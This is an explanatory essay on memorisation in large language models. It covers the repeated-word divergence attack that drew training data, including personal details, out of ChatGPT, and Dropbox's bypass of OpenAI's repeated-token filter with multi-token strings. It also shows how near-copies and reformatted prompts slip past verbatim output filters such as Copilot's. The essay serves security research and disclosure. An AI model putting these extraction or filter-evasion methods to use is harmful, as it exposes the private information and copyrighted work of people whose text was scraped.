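# Memorisation and divergence in large language models, and whether patching one exploit removes the risk

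## Memorisation, divergence, and the difference between an exploit and a vulnerability

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of text, much of it taken from the public web, and stores some of that text word for word. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, would print passages of its training data when asked to repeat a single word forever. OpenAI could easily block such requests. The researchers argued that doing so would stop their attack but leave two flaws in place, because the model would still hold the text and other inputs could still make it depart from its trained behaviour. If they are right, a developer who blocks one attack learns little about whether the next one will work.

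### How developers make a chat model

A model handles text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. For any run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might follow. Developers train a base model by feeding it passages of text and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that came next in each passage. The training objective rewards both learning English grammar and memorising a particular web page, because both raise these probabilities. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, therefore find it unsurprising that base models sometimes emit memorised text.

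A base model continues whatever text it gets. Given an exam question, it may well add three more. To turn it into a chat model, developers first train it to follow instructions, usually in the form of a conversation, and then optimise it to give answers that people rate highly under guidelines that include refusing certain requests. The finished service also places each user's message inside a fixed template that marks whose turn it is, so the model replies instead of continuing the user's sentence. The template alone hinders the simplest way to extract memorised text, which is to type the start of a passage and let the model finish it.

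### Memorisation, extraction and divergence

Memorisation means that the weights encode a specific piece of training text, so that the model can give that text a very high probability. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt $p$ and the tokens before it:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_\ell \mid p)=\prod_{t=1}^{\ell}P(y_t \mid p,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

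Such products shrink quickly. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 0.5 would produce a given run of 50 tokens about once in $10^{15}$ attempts, while one that gave each token 0.95 would do so about once in 13. *How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. After the words about Tom and Daisy being careless people, Llama 1 13B, an older model from Meta, assigns the book's exact continuation a probability of 0.1431, or about one in seven. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France or imitating Fitzgerald's style well does not count as memorisation in this sense.

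Extraction is getting a model to output text it has memorised, as when ChatGPT printed a stranger's email signature, including the contact details. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, describes memorisation as a fact about the model and extraction as a fact about its outputs. A model must have memorised text before anyone can extract it.

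How much training text an attacker could get from a model depends on what the attacker already has. A passage is discoverably memorised if the model completes it when given its beginning, as when the opening of the *Gatsby* sentence produces the rest. It is extractably memorised if an attacker without the training data can find a prompt that produces it, as when a model given random five-token pieces of Wikipedia outputs a passage from its training set. Nasr and colleagues compared the two on GPT-Neo 6B, a model with a public training set. Of 5,010 passages that the model completed from their beginnings, only 1,799 also appeared in several hundred billion tokens of output from random prompts. Another 618 appeared in that output although the model had failed to complete them. The completion test therefore misses some text that an attacker could get, although researchers often treat it as an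 upper limit.

The 2023 definition of extractable memorisation does not limit how many queries an adversary can make. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) adds a limit. It requires that the model give the passage a higher probability than it gives comparable text it never trained on, and that a fixed procedure almost certainly produce the passage within a realistic number of queries. By the first requirement alone, Llama 3.1 70B has memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 per cent of the book would come out verbatim within 100,000 attempts per passage. Some memorised passages had probabilities so low that sampling them at a thousand queries a second would take several times the age of the universe.

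Divergence is when a chat model departs from its trained chat behaviour and produces unrelated text. For example, a model asked to repeat a word does so several hundred times and then switches to something else. Most of what follows is nonsense, and a small part is memorised text. In their 2025 paper, Nasr and colleagues made all 12 open models they tested diverge, but LLaMA 65B produced memorised text in less than 0.14 per cent of cases. Other prompts do extract training text from that model, so a model can diverge and hold memorised text without the divergence exposing much of it.

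### The usual test

The standard test for memorisation uses 100 consecutive tokens from the training data. The tester prompts the model with the first 50 and has it generate 50 more by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. The passage counts as memorised if the output exactly matches its last 50 tokens. Google uses the same split on its own models, and for *Gemini 2.5* (2025) its researchers sampled more than 700,000 training documents.

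The 50-token length, about 37 words, is meant to rule out coincidence. Nasr and colleagues looked for accidental overlaps with news articles written after the training data was collected, found none longer than 25 tokens apart from direct quotations, and doubled that figure to be safe. Cooper and colleagues later tested shorter matches on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, by comparing 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff with 5,000 from after it. With a 10-token target, the model completed 7.54 per cent of the passages it had trained on and 1.84 per cent of those it could not have seen, so predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. At 50 tokens the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent. If the prompt already contains the passage, the output is not evidence of memorisation, because a capable chat model will copy out a sentence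 on request whether or not the sentence was in its training data.

Requiring an exact match, by contrast, understates memorisation. In the *Gatsby* example, the most probable continuation ends in an ellipsis where the book has a full stop, so the standard test would record a failure. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) also counts approximate matches, and reports a relative increase of roughly 24 times over exact ones. A low score on the standard test can therefore mean either that a model has memorised little or that it has memorised a lot with small errors.

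### What the second stage of training leaves in place

A low score can also result from testing a chat model. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had already extracted from ChatGPT, gave the model the beginning of each, and asked for the last 50 tokens. It completed 3.5 per cent of them exactly. A sibling model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but not to hold conversations, completed 75 per cent when given the same beginnings. The chat model must have memorised the text too, because it had printed all of these passages under a different prompt.

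The researchers' explanation is that fine-tuning is too short to make the model forget much of what it memorised. Forgetting can take several passes through new data, and pre-training often lasts orders of magnitude longer than fine-tuning. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and their sample could not have shown otherwise because they chose passages that the chat model had already leaked, which excluded anything fine-tuning had erased. The experiment establishes that a chat model can retain a passage and almost never complete it, but not how much of all the memorised text survives.

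Measurements inside the network support the same conclusion, at least for facts. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, ran pairs of true and false statements through base models and their chat counterparts. They copied internal activations from the true statement into the false one, position by position, to find where the network stores the fact. These were the positions where copying changed whether the model judged the statement true. For Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting maps for the base and chat models correlated at 0.98 or above on all seven datasets. The internal direction that governs refusal, by contrast, differed between the two models. The finding about facts may not extend to verbatim text. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) cites earlier work in which post-training eroded memorised random strings more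 than natural-language facts. Models can also memorise post-training data. Barbero and Gu (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, got open models to repeat large amounts of it.

So the second stage mostly changes what the model outputs, and a chat model can look far more private than it is. The people most directly exposed are those whose details were on web pages that a company scraped. Nasr and colleagues found memorised personal information in 16.9 per cent of the ChatGPT outputs they checked. Memorisation also affects authors. In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT, when given the start of a *Times* article, would reproduce hundreds of words of the rest with scattered changes. A developer who trains a model on medical or financial records, and then relies on a reassuring test of the chat version, may expose the records without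 knowing it. Newer models may be better at not revealing personal information. Google reports none in the memorised outputs of Gemma 3 or the Gemini 2 models, but those results come from the 50-and-50 test, which detects only text that a model reproduces when given the start of the same passage.

### Exploits, vulnerabilities and the two conditions for a leak

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in a system that someone could attack, and an exploit is a particular attack that uses it. In the blog post accompanying the 2023 paper, the researchers explained the difference with a database. Many websites insert what a visitor types into a command in SQL, the language that databases use. If the program puts the text directly into the command, a visitor can enter an instruction instead of a username, such as one containing "drop table", which deletes a table of records. Inserting the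 text this way is the vulnerability, and the malicious username is the exploit. A firewall that blocks every request containing "drop table" stops this exploit but leaves the database open to other injected instructions, such as one that copies the records out. Fixing the vulnerability requires rebuilding the commands so that the database never treats a visitor's text as an instruction.

In the case of ChatGPT, the repeated-word request is the exploit, and a filter that looks for repeated words is the firewall. The post is less clear about what the vulnerability is. The researchers first name only memorisation, but a few lines later they name two vulnerabilities, divergence and the memorisation of training data. The definition affects how one judges a repair, such as altering the network so that repetition no longer makes it diverge. If memorisation is the only vulnerability, this is just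 another patch, but if divergence is also a vulnerability, the change repairs at least part of it and leaves memorisation untouched. In their 2025 paper, Nasr and colleagues report that a patch had stopped their particular attack but that the general problem of divergence remained.

The second formulation is more useful, as long as it is clear that the two flaws play different roles. Training text can leak only if the model has memorised it and something causes the model to output it. Divergence can cause this, as can supplying the beginning of the passage or further training that returns a chat model to plain continuation. Blocking one of these methods doesn't stop the others, including those that nobody has discovered, whereas removing the text from the weights stops them all. A developer could in principle get the same safety by blocking every method, but nobody has a complete list of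 them.

A shop needs the customer table in its database, so it has to guard access to it, but a chatbot seldom needs its verbatim copy of a web page, so its developer can try to remove the copy itself. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes similar options: a developer can refuse certain prompts, check outputs against a database of protected works, or train the model differently so that it memorises less.

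All this assumes that the text is in the model, and extraction results support that assumption. Five-token prompts taken from Wikipedia drew hundreds of thousands of distinct 50-token training passages out of GPT-Neo 6B. The prompts were too short to contain those passages, so the information must have come from the weights. Some people still dispute that the text is there. OpenAI answered the *Times* by calling its prompting misuse, and the economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick infringes too, since one can read any newspaper article off it by measuring it in exactly the right way. On that view the prompt supplies the text. But Cowen's comparison doesn't fit these prompts, because the instructions for measuring the toothpick would have to contain the whole article.

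There is also some evidence that developers can keep text out of the weights. For *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's researchers ran the 50-and-50 test on about a million training samples. They detected memorisation in every ordinary version of Gemma but none in a version trained with differential privacy, a method that limits how much any single example can influence the model. However, the test could have missed memorised text that other prompts would draw out, as shown by the chat model that completed only 3.5 per cent of passages it demonstrably held.

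## The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT

On 11 July 2023 Milad Nasr, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was working on an unrelated paper when he noticed that ChatGPT behaved oddly when told to say the word "poem" repeatedly. He and his colleagues did not understand why until 31 July, when they compared some of the output with The Pile, a public collection of text that researchers use to train language models, and found long stretches of it there word for word. Other people posted about the same behaviour online in early August, but Nasr and colleagues report that those people did not realise the model was reproducing training data either. By the time the team published its findings, OpenAI was claiming a hundred million weekly users, and as far as the team could tell nobody else had noticed how much training text the model could emit.

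The team sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published the paper on 28 November, after the 90 days that security researchers usually allow for a fix. ChatGPT then began flagging requests to repeat a word forever as violations of its terms of service, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*.

Researchers had extracted training text before, but on a much smaller scale and from easier targets. The best-known earlier attack recovered about 600 passages from GPT-2, which anyone could download and which OpenAI had not trained to withhold anything. ChatGPT was a closed commercial product, reachable only through a chat interface. Cooper (2024), in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, calls the 2023 work the first successful large-scale extraction attack on such a product, though Cooper co-wrote that work.

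### Checking the output against the web

Most of what ChatGPT produced after it stopped repeating the word was nonsense, and some of the rest was fluent prose that it could have made up. Text counted as extracted only if it came from the training data, which OpenAI keeps secret. In the GPT-2 study, the researchers had searched Google for candidate passages one at a time. This was impractical for tens of millions of tokens, so Nasr and colleagues built a substitute for the training data. They merged four of the largest public training collections (The Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma) into nine terabytes of text, most of it from the web. AI companies scrape many of the same web pages, and models are most likely to memorise text that exists in many copies, so a passage that ChatGPT had memorised had a good chance of appearing in at least one of the four collections.

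Reading through nine terabytes for every fragment of output would take far too long, so the team used a suffix array, an index that makes such searches fast. A suffix is everything from some position in a text to its end, so "banana" has six: banana, anana, nana, ana, na and a. In alphabetical order they run a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. The index stores only their starting positions in that order, which are 5, 3, 1, 0, 4 and 2, counting from zero. Any string that occurs in a text is the beginning of one of its suffixes, so a program can find it by searching the sorted list. To look for "nan", the program starts in the middle of the list, at "banana". That comes before "nan" alphabetically, so the program discards the first four entries. It then tries "na", which is also too early, and then "nana", which begins with "nan".

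Each comparison halves what is left to search, so searching a text of nine trillion characters takes only about 43 comparisons. The index took up 45 terabytes, five times as much as the text, so the team had to split it into 32 parts and load them into memory in turn. Building it and running every search in the paper took three weeks on one large machine.

The team applied the 50-token threshold described earlier and discarded matches with very little variety, such as runs of blank space or lists of numbers. The choice of 50 affects the totals, but the models' ranking stayed mostly the same when the researchers tried other lengths.

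A match does not strictly prove that OpenAI trained on that page, but some of the strings leave very little room for coincidence. The output included web addresses containing random characters and an exact Bitcoin address, which a model could hardly produce by imitating the style of the web. The bigger error is undercounting, because the collection lacks much of what OpenAI used. The researchers searched Google by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 on the web, whereas the automatic method had matched only 70. Part of that gap may be because the manual search accepted nearly verbatim text and the automatic one did not.

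By extrapolating from smaller portions of their collection, the researchers estimated that doubling its size would turn up only about 20 per cent more matches, provided the new text resembled the old. The source of the text also seems to matter, since RefinedWeb is more than twice the size of The Pile but yielded fewer matches.

A real attacker might not have nine terabytes of web text, and would need another way to tell memorised passages from invented ones. The paper proposes a score that divides the model's perplexity on a passage, which measures how poorly the model predicts the text, by a measure of how well an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Text that is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict is probably memorised. Nasr and colleagues call the score highly accurate, but the precision they report, judged by web search, is a little above 30 per cent. Since 150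 of the 494 outputs, or 30 per cent, were memorised, the score seems to do little better than picking outputs at random. An attacker would probably use a search engine, as the researchers did.

### What came out

Before trying the repeated word, the team ran the ordinary test for comparison. They gave gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, fragments of five random tokens and asked it to write them down and continue. It typically copied the fragment, greeted the user and offered to help. Of 50 million tokens of output, 0.02 per cent, or about 10,000, belonged to a matching passage. The figure for OPT 1.3B, a much smaller and weaker model from Meta, was 0.031 per cent. On this test alone, ChatGPT would have ranked as the most private model in the study.

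Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word raised the rate of memorised text about 150-fold, to roughly 3 per cent of the output, and to more than 5 per cent in the strongest configuration. The 3 per cent figure is around three times the 0.85 per cent that the researchers measured for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, its non-conversational counterpart, when they gave that model random fragments. The gap is a little surprising, because the two rates should be similar if divergence simply returns a chat model to its earlier state. The comparison is fragile, though. In a smaller run for their 2025 paper, Nasr and colleagues got 2.48 per cent from the instruct model, which closes most of the gap.

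With $200 of queries, the team recovered more than 10,000 different passages. The 2025 paper gives a precise count of 27,171 for the same amount. Several hundred passages were over 1,000 characters long, and the longest, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000. The passages included paragraphs from novels, the whole of Poe's "The Raven", the abstract of an article in *Nature*, references from hundreds of other research papers, and a good deal of stray JavaScript that had not been cleaned out of the training data. Sometimes the model ran two memorised texts together, as when it mixed the wording of two common software licences.

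Much of this is harmless, such as a list of countries in alphabetical order. The personal information is more serious, though the figure given earlier, 16.9 per cent of outputs, needs careful interpretation. The researchers used pattern-matching and a language model to flag apparent personal details in 15,000 outputs, including phone and fax numbers, email and street addresses, social media handles, names and birthdays. They then looked up each flagged string in the nine-terabyte collection to exclude details that the model had invented. When an output appeared to contain personal details, they were genuine 85.8 per cent of the time.

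The 16.9 per cent is a share of 15,000 outputs produced by the attack, not of ordinary conversations or of people. It amounts to about 2,500 outputs, while the researchers write of recovering the details of dozens of individuals. For the 2025 paper, they used pattern-matching alone to look only for phone numbers and email addresses, and found them in 1,455 of 15,309 outputs, or 9.5 per cent.

The attacker also had very little control over the output. The choice of word had some influence, as "book" and "poem" tended to produce literature, and sexual words produced explicit text. But the attacker could not use this method to request a particular person's address or a particular novel. That required a different attack, described in the 2025 paper, in which the same researchers fine-tuned the model.

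### Estimating how much more there was

The team stopped when it reached its $200 budget, but the model was still producing new passages. Estimating how many a richer attacker would have found is similar to estimating how many fish live in a lake. Ecologists can catch and mark $N$ fish, put them back, later catch $K$ more, and count how many of those, $L$, are marked. The estimate for the lake is $NK/L$. If they mark 100 fish and then find 10 marked ones in a catch of 50, the lake probably has about 500 fish.

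This assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch. Memorised passages differ enormously in how often a model emits them, so a second sample contains too many of the same easy ones and the estimate comes out much too low. Nasr and colleagues instead used Good-Turing estimation, which Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed at Bletchley Park while breaking German ciphers. It allows for items with very different probabilities. Its basic formula gives the chance that the next item will be one that nobody has seen yet:

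$$P(\text{next item is new}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of observations so far, counting repeats, and $N_1$ is the number of items seen exactly once. This works because an observation taken out of the sample would be new to the rest only if its item appeared once, and that is true of $N_1$ of the $N$ observations.

ChatGPT had emitted over 93 per cent of its memorised passages once and another 4 per cent twice. Very few had appeared more than a handful of times. This puts $N_1/N$ at around 0.8, so about four in five of the next memorised passages would have been new. To look further ahead, the researchers ran a simulation that repeatedly drew a new or an old passage according to the estimated probabilities and updated the counts. The simulation suggested that ChatGPT had memorised at least 1.5 million different 50-token sequences.

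They then advised readers not to rely on that number, because they had already seen the method fail on GPT-Neo 6B. Since that model is free to download, they could generate as much output as their computers allowed. From a billion tokens of output, the method predicted a total of about 3.6 million memorised sequences, but when they generated 500 times as much, they found over 30 million. The prediction became reliable only once they had about 500 million memorised examples, and they had well over a thousand times fewer from ChatGPT. This is probably because a small sample consists mostly of passages that come out easily and misses those the model emits only once in a billion tokens, of which there may be a great many.

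The researchers' preferred estimate is much higher. ChatGPT was producing new passages faster than any of the public models they studied, and it showed hardly any sign of slowing down. If it had eventually slowed in the way GPT-Neo did, the total would have been hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. Those two figures agree only if the sequences overlap heavily, as they would, since a passage of 100 tokens contains 51 sequences of 50. The assumption about slowing is very uncertain. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how big the model was or how long it had trained, and one small open model is weak evidence of how ChatGPT's output of new passages would have slowed, so I would not treat the gigabyte as a measurement.

 

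It is safe to conclude that the passages the team extracted for $200 were a small part of what the model had memorised, and that most of the memorised text was still in the weights when OpenAI began to block the prompt.

### The same passages under an ordinary prompt

The attack had revealed part of ChatGPT's training data, so the researchers could run the completion test on passages the chat model was known to have memorised. It completed only 3.5 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent for the instruct model.

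Small copying errors do not explain the difference. Allowing up to five wrong tokens out of 50 raises the chat model's score only to about 7.5 per cent and the instruct model's to 84. The chat model mostly did not attempt a continuation. In one example, the researchers gave it the opening of an encyclopaedia entry on the BBC, cut off just before the number of staff, and asked it to continue. It replied that the user had not provided complete information, then began an answer of its own. The researchers later showed that it had memorised the passage.

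OpenAI probably fine-tuned the two models on different data, yet both had memorised the same passages. The memorisation therefore most likely came from their shared pre-training.

The experiment does not show how much the original base model had memorised. OpenAI never released that model, so the researchers used the instruct model instead, which had also been through some fine-tuning. The base model might have completed more than 75 per cent. The longest passages are unlikely to be typical, since a model that can recite 4,000 characters of a document has presumably memorised it thoroughly.

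It is also unclear what hides the memorisation. The chat model differs from the instruct model in both its training and the template around each message. Either could stop the model from continuing a passage, and comparing the two models cannot separate their effects. In the 2025 paper, Nasr and colleagues suggest that the training and template together may be responsible.

That paper partly fills the gap left by the missing base model, because Meta had published both the base and the chat versions of LLaMA 2. The researchers gave each version 1,000 short fragments of Wikipedia. In the largest base model, with 70 billion parameters, 4.11 per cent of the output tokens belonged to memorised passages, compared with 0.0 per cent in the chat model. For the two smaller sizes, the rate fell from 1.4 and 0.7 per cent to zero. A short round of fine-tuning brought some memorised output back, so chat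 training had not erased all of the text, which the zeros alone could not have shown.

### Which words worked

The attack led ChatGPT to emit training data only when the repeated word was a single token. Common words such as "poem" are single tokens, while many rarer words consist of two or more. When the researchers asked for a multi-token word, the model either kept repeating it correctly or replied that doing so would not be productive.

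Nasr and colleagues could not examine this more closely in the chat model because OpenAI did not publish its output probabilities. OpenAI did publish them for the instruct model, so the researchers measured how likely that model was to repeat a word once more after a given number of repetitions. For single-token words, the probability fell rapidly after about 250 repetitions, from 90 per cent to below 0.1 per cent. For words of two or three tokens, it was still above 99 per cent after several thousand. The researchers guessed at the cause but did not claim to have explained it.

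Single-token words also varied in how much training data they produced, with "company" yielding over 164 times as much as "know". Some words made the model diverge less often, and some led to less memorised text even when it did diverge. Someone who tested a model or a repair using only "know", "thing" or "to" would have seen almost nothing and might reasonably have concluded that repetition was harmless.

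### Other models

In 2023 the researchers wrote that the attack was specific to gpt-3.5-turbo and, as far as they knew, did not work on any other production model they had tested. The peer-reviewed 2025 paper partly revises this. The attack still did not work on GPT-4, but Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came out after the attack was public, diverged in 44 per cent of 3,750 attempts. Of the tokens it produced after diverging, 0.35 per cent were verbatim training data, from just 23 documents. The experiment cost $113, a little over half of what the researchers had spent to extract thousands of passages from ChatGPT.

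In the open models too, frequent divergence did not imply frequent leakage. Pythia 1.4B, a small research model, diverged 85.3 per cent of the time, compared with 32.3 per cent for OPT 1.3B, yet Pythia's output turned into memorised text in less than 0.05 per cent of cases. Pythia had memorised plenty of text, since prompting it with random fragments of Wikipedia extracted over 800,000 different training sequences.

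Google has continued to run the test on its own models. For *Gemini 2.5*, its researchers prompted the models 3,750 times in total, using 125 single-token characters.

| Model | Attempts that diverged | Memorised share of the divergent output |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite | about 69% | about 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 family | about 59% | about 0.2% |

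About twenty months after the attack became public, repetition still made Google's newest models diverge more than half the time, and more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro had. The memorised share was lower, and Google's researchers say the memorised text was often boilerplate code or web content. If the outputs were of similar length, multiplying the two columns gives a rough idea of how much memorised text an attempt yields overall. The results are 0.15, 0.14 and 0.12 per cent, which is no clear change given how heavily Google rounded its figures. When a model did not diverge, it had often refused or misunderstood the request.

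These low yields are reassuring about the characters Google tried. They are weaker evidence about other tokens, because the choice of token changed the yield on ChatGPT more than a hundredfold. Single letters were among both the best and the worst choices on ChatGPT, so Google's 125 characters may well cover a fair range, but the most productive token was a whole word.

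## Filters on prompts and outputs, and what got past them

A developer who learns that a certain prompt makes a model leak training data can respond without changing the model. A prompt filter refuses prompts that resemble the attack, and an output filter blocks text that matches the training data before the user sees it. OpenAI used a prompt filter against the repeated-word attack. GitHub had already built an output filter into Copilot, its programming assistant, to stop it from suggesting other people's code word for word.

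### The filter on repeated tokens

OpenAI's filter refused prompts that repeated a single token too many times. In *Bye Bye Bye*, an article for the file-storage company Dropbox, Breitenbach and Wood (2024) write in one place that the filter was introduced after the 2023 paper was published, and in another that it was already running by the time the paper came out. It was certainly working on 4 January 2024, when OpenAI's API refused a test prompt that consisted of one repeated token.

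Dropbox was interested because its products used OpenAI's models. In April 2023, months before anyone connected repetition with training data, its engineers found that long repeated strings in a prompt could make the models ignore their instructions. In a later test, they put 16,000 copies of a one-token word between two questions. GPT-3.5 did not answer the first question and then repeated one short sentence until it reached its length limit. The engineers had thought such answers were made up. After reading the 2023 paper, they suspected divergence, and in January 2024 they found a way to cause it that the new filter did not stop.

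The filter checked for repetition of one token, so the engineers repeated a string of two. A sequence such as A B A B gets past the filter because no token matches the one before it. On 8 January, a two-token string repeated 2,048 times led GPT-3.5 to return parts of the manual for a small command-line program. A day later, another string repeated 12,000 times led GPT-4 to return a passage from the Book of Genesis. The engineers had found the first string by chance, and they later published a script that searches for more.

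They reported the findings to OpenAI on 24 January. By 29 January the filter also blocked repeated strings of several tokens. OpenAI confirmed the findings as vulnerabilities. However, the findings were new exploits of the same two flaws under the distinction the 2023 researchers had drawn.

The gap arose because OpenAI built its filter to fit the 2023 paper, which had reported that the attack worked only with single-token words. The wider rule covers more prompts, but it still relies on a definition, set in advance, of what an attack looks like. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) later showed that repeating similar tokens, rather than identical ones, can also make a model diverge, and a search for exact repeats could miss those prompts.

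### How much the Dropbox examples prove

GPT-3.5's answer matched the online manual in four places, with runs of 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens. Breitenbach and Wood add these up and describe more than 100 sequential tokens, but other words separate the runs. The 2023 study would have counted none of this text as memorised, because no run reaches its 50-token threshold. But that threshold was deliberately strict, and two of the runs are longer than the 25 tokens the study allowed for coincidence. Four matches with one page in a single answer are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the model had almost certainly memorised the manual, perhaps in a slightly different version.

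The Genesis passage nearly matched the 2016 edition of the English Standard Version, but the same prompt did not always produce it. With 13,000 repetitions, GPT-4 added verses from 2 Samuel and Esther.

Dropbox did not report how many strings its engineers tried, how many made the models diverge, or how much of the resulting text was memorised. Two-token repetition may have been nearly as productive as the 2023 attack, or the two examples may have been lucky finds. Both texts exist in many copies online, so they are among the easiest for a model to memorise and the least harmful to leak. The examples show that the first filter could be bypassed, but not that doing so would have exposed private information.

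The outputs also may not have been divergence, which means a departure into *unrelated* text. The string that produced the manual contained the program's name, and one word of the other string suits the Genesis passage, which describes Rebekah at the well. The models may have been responding to the apparent subject of a very odd prompt. However, when the engineers asked GPT-4 directly for the known versions of a verse from the passage, they could not get the same wording. They report no such comparison for the manual. Whether this was divergence matters for explaining why repetition works, but much less for judging the filter, since the models produced training text either way.

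### Repetition in the prompt and in the output

The Dropbox result conflicts less than it seems to with the 2023 finding that multi-token words never cause divergence, because the two teams mostly tested different things. The 2023 researchers based their finding on asking the model to repeat a word, so the model had to produce the repetitions itself. Dropbox put thousands of repetitions into the prompt.

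When a model is producing the repetitions, it diverges only if the next repetition becomes improbable. In the 2023 measurements, this hardly happened for words of two or three tokens. When the user supplies the repetitions, the model starts a new reply after a long, strange message and does not have to continue the repetition. The message need not contain an instruction to repeat.

One of Dropbox's experiments fits this explanation. On 12 January the engineers asked GPT-4 to repeat a two-token phrase forever, and it produced more than 10,700 tokens without diverging before the connection closed after ten minutes. The engineers were worried about the cost of such requests, and OpenAI responded with a time limit. The result also agrees with the 2023 finding on a different model.

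It is only one request, and neither team ran the controlled comparison, with the same model and the same strings in both positions. "Never" may have been too strong anyway. In *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, Cooper, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, describes requests to repeat two- or three-token sequences as "more variable" in causing divergence. OpenAI would have been wise to treat the single-token finding as a description of what the researchers had tried, not as a limit on what could work.

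### How to block every exact copy

An output filter avoids this guessing because it doesn't matter which prompt produced the text. However, it is difficult to check each answer against hundreds of gigabytes of training data quickly enough. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) solved this problem in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, then showed why the solution was not enough.

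Each time the model proposes a token, their filter checks whether that token and the nine before it form a string that occurs in the training data. If they do, the filter sets the token's probability to zero and the model uses its next choice. One check per token is enough because the filter checks every ten-token string when its last token is proposed. An exact 50-token copy contains 41 such strings and would have to pass a check for each one.

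To store the strings compactly, the researchers used a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. Adding a string means running it through several fixed formulas, each of which gives a position in the row, and setting the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a string, a program computes its positions again. If any of those bits is 0, nobody ever added the string. If all are 1, the string is probably in the collection, although other strings may have set the same bits. A Bloom filter can therefore raise a false alarm but cannot miss a string it holds. For $N$ strings and a false-alarm rate $p$, it needs

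$$m=-\frac{N\ln p}{(\ln 2)^2}$$

bits. At a rate of 1 per cent, which the researchers used, this is about 9.6 bits per string, however long the string is.

The filter was built for The Pile, the 800-gigabyte collection used to train GPT-Neo. Storing every ten-token string would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. Because models mostly memorise repeated text, the filter kept only strings that occurred at least ten times, which reduced its size to 1.6 gigabytes. One processor core could make 10,000 checks in about 50 milliseconds, and a 50-token output needed 42 checks on average.

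The researchers then tested GPT-Neo 6B on 30,000 training passages. The model completed more than 12,000 of them exactly without the filter and four with it. All four occurred fewer than ten times in the training data, so they were not in the filter.

Those four passages point to a weakness for privacy. The compact filter omits text that appears on only a few pages, and a person's email signature may appear on just two or three, while a song lyric or software licence appears on thousands. A company that runs large models could easily store the larger version, which takes up 40.5 gigabytes, but near-copies would still be a problem.

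### Why near-copies pass

If the filter blocks the word "and" in the middle of a memorised passage, the model may well write "&" instead. Every ten-token string that includes the "&" then differs from the original, so the model can write nine more tokens of the original before the filter blocks another one. Changing about one token in ten is enough to get a whole passage through. Ippolito and colleagues found misspellings, altered punctuation and extra spaces as well as substituted words, and most 50-token outputs needed fewer than five changes. A human reader would consider many of these outputs the same text as the original.

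The filter made outputs less similar to the original on average, because a substitution often led the model to continue with different text. But for 0.16 per cent of the passages, the filtered output was noticeably closer to the original than the unfiltered one.

The researchers counted near-copies using a threshold of 0.75 on BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how many short runs of words two texts share. By this measure, unfiltered GPT-Neo reproduced up to twice as many passages as an exact comparison found. They warn that the measure can overcount or undercount near-copies.

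The gap has since widened in at least one company's models. In its reports on Gemini, Google counts a 50-token continuation as approximately memorised if edits to no more than five tokens, or 10 per cent, would turn it into the original. Roughly the same number of edits is enough to evade the ten-token filter. *Gemini 2.5* reports that approximate memorisation was about 1.5 times as common as exact memorisation in Gemma and 14 times as common in Gemini 1.5. A filter that blocked only exact 50-token copies would have missed more than nine in ten of the passages Google counted for Gemini 1.5. Newer models memorise far less in total, so approximate copies make up a larger share of a smaller amount.

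Users can also cause the changes that get text past a filter. GitHub said in 2022 that Copilot's filter withheld suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code, ignoring spaces. When the researchers typed the beginning of a famous function from the video game *Quake*, Copilot stopped before completing it. When they presented the same code as a comment, or gave the variables French names, it wrote out the rest in the same style. Sometimes the user didn't need to disguise anything. Given ordinary passages that appear in many places, Copilot made small errors or changed the capitalisation, and the filter missed the result.

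The researchers checked whether text models could do the same. They gave two versions of GPT-3 the first 100 words of each of 42 open-source licences, either unchanged or with altered formatting, and counted how many licences each model continued nearly word for word.

| Format of the prompt | Original GPT-3 Davinci | GPT-3 Davinci v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 23 | 30 |
| Double spaces | 8 | 25 |
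| All lower case | 14 | 25 |
| All capitals | 1 | 13 |

The continuations followed the format of the prompt. A filter could easily catch these changes by ignoring spaces and capitals when it compares texts. Translated variable names are harder to catch, and paraphrase is harder still. Ippolito and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the styles in advance, and that more capable models will be able to write in more of them. OpenAI had the same difficulty with repeated tokens, except that here the developer has to anticipate forms of output instead of input.

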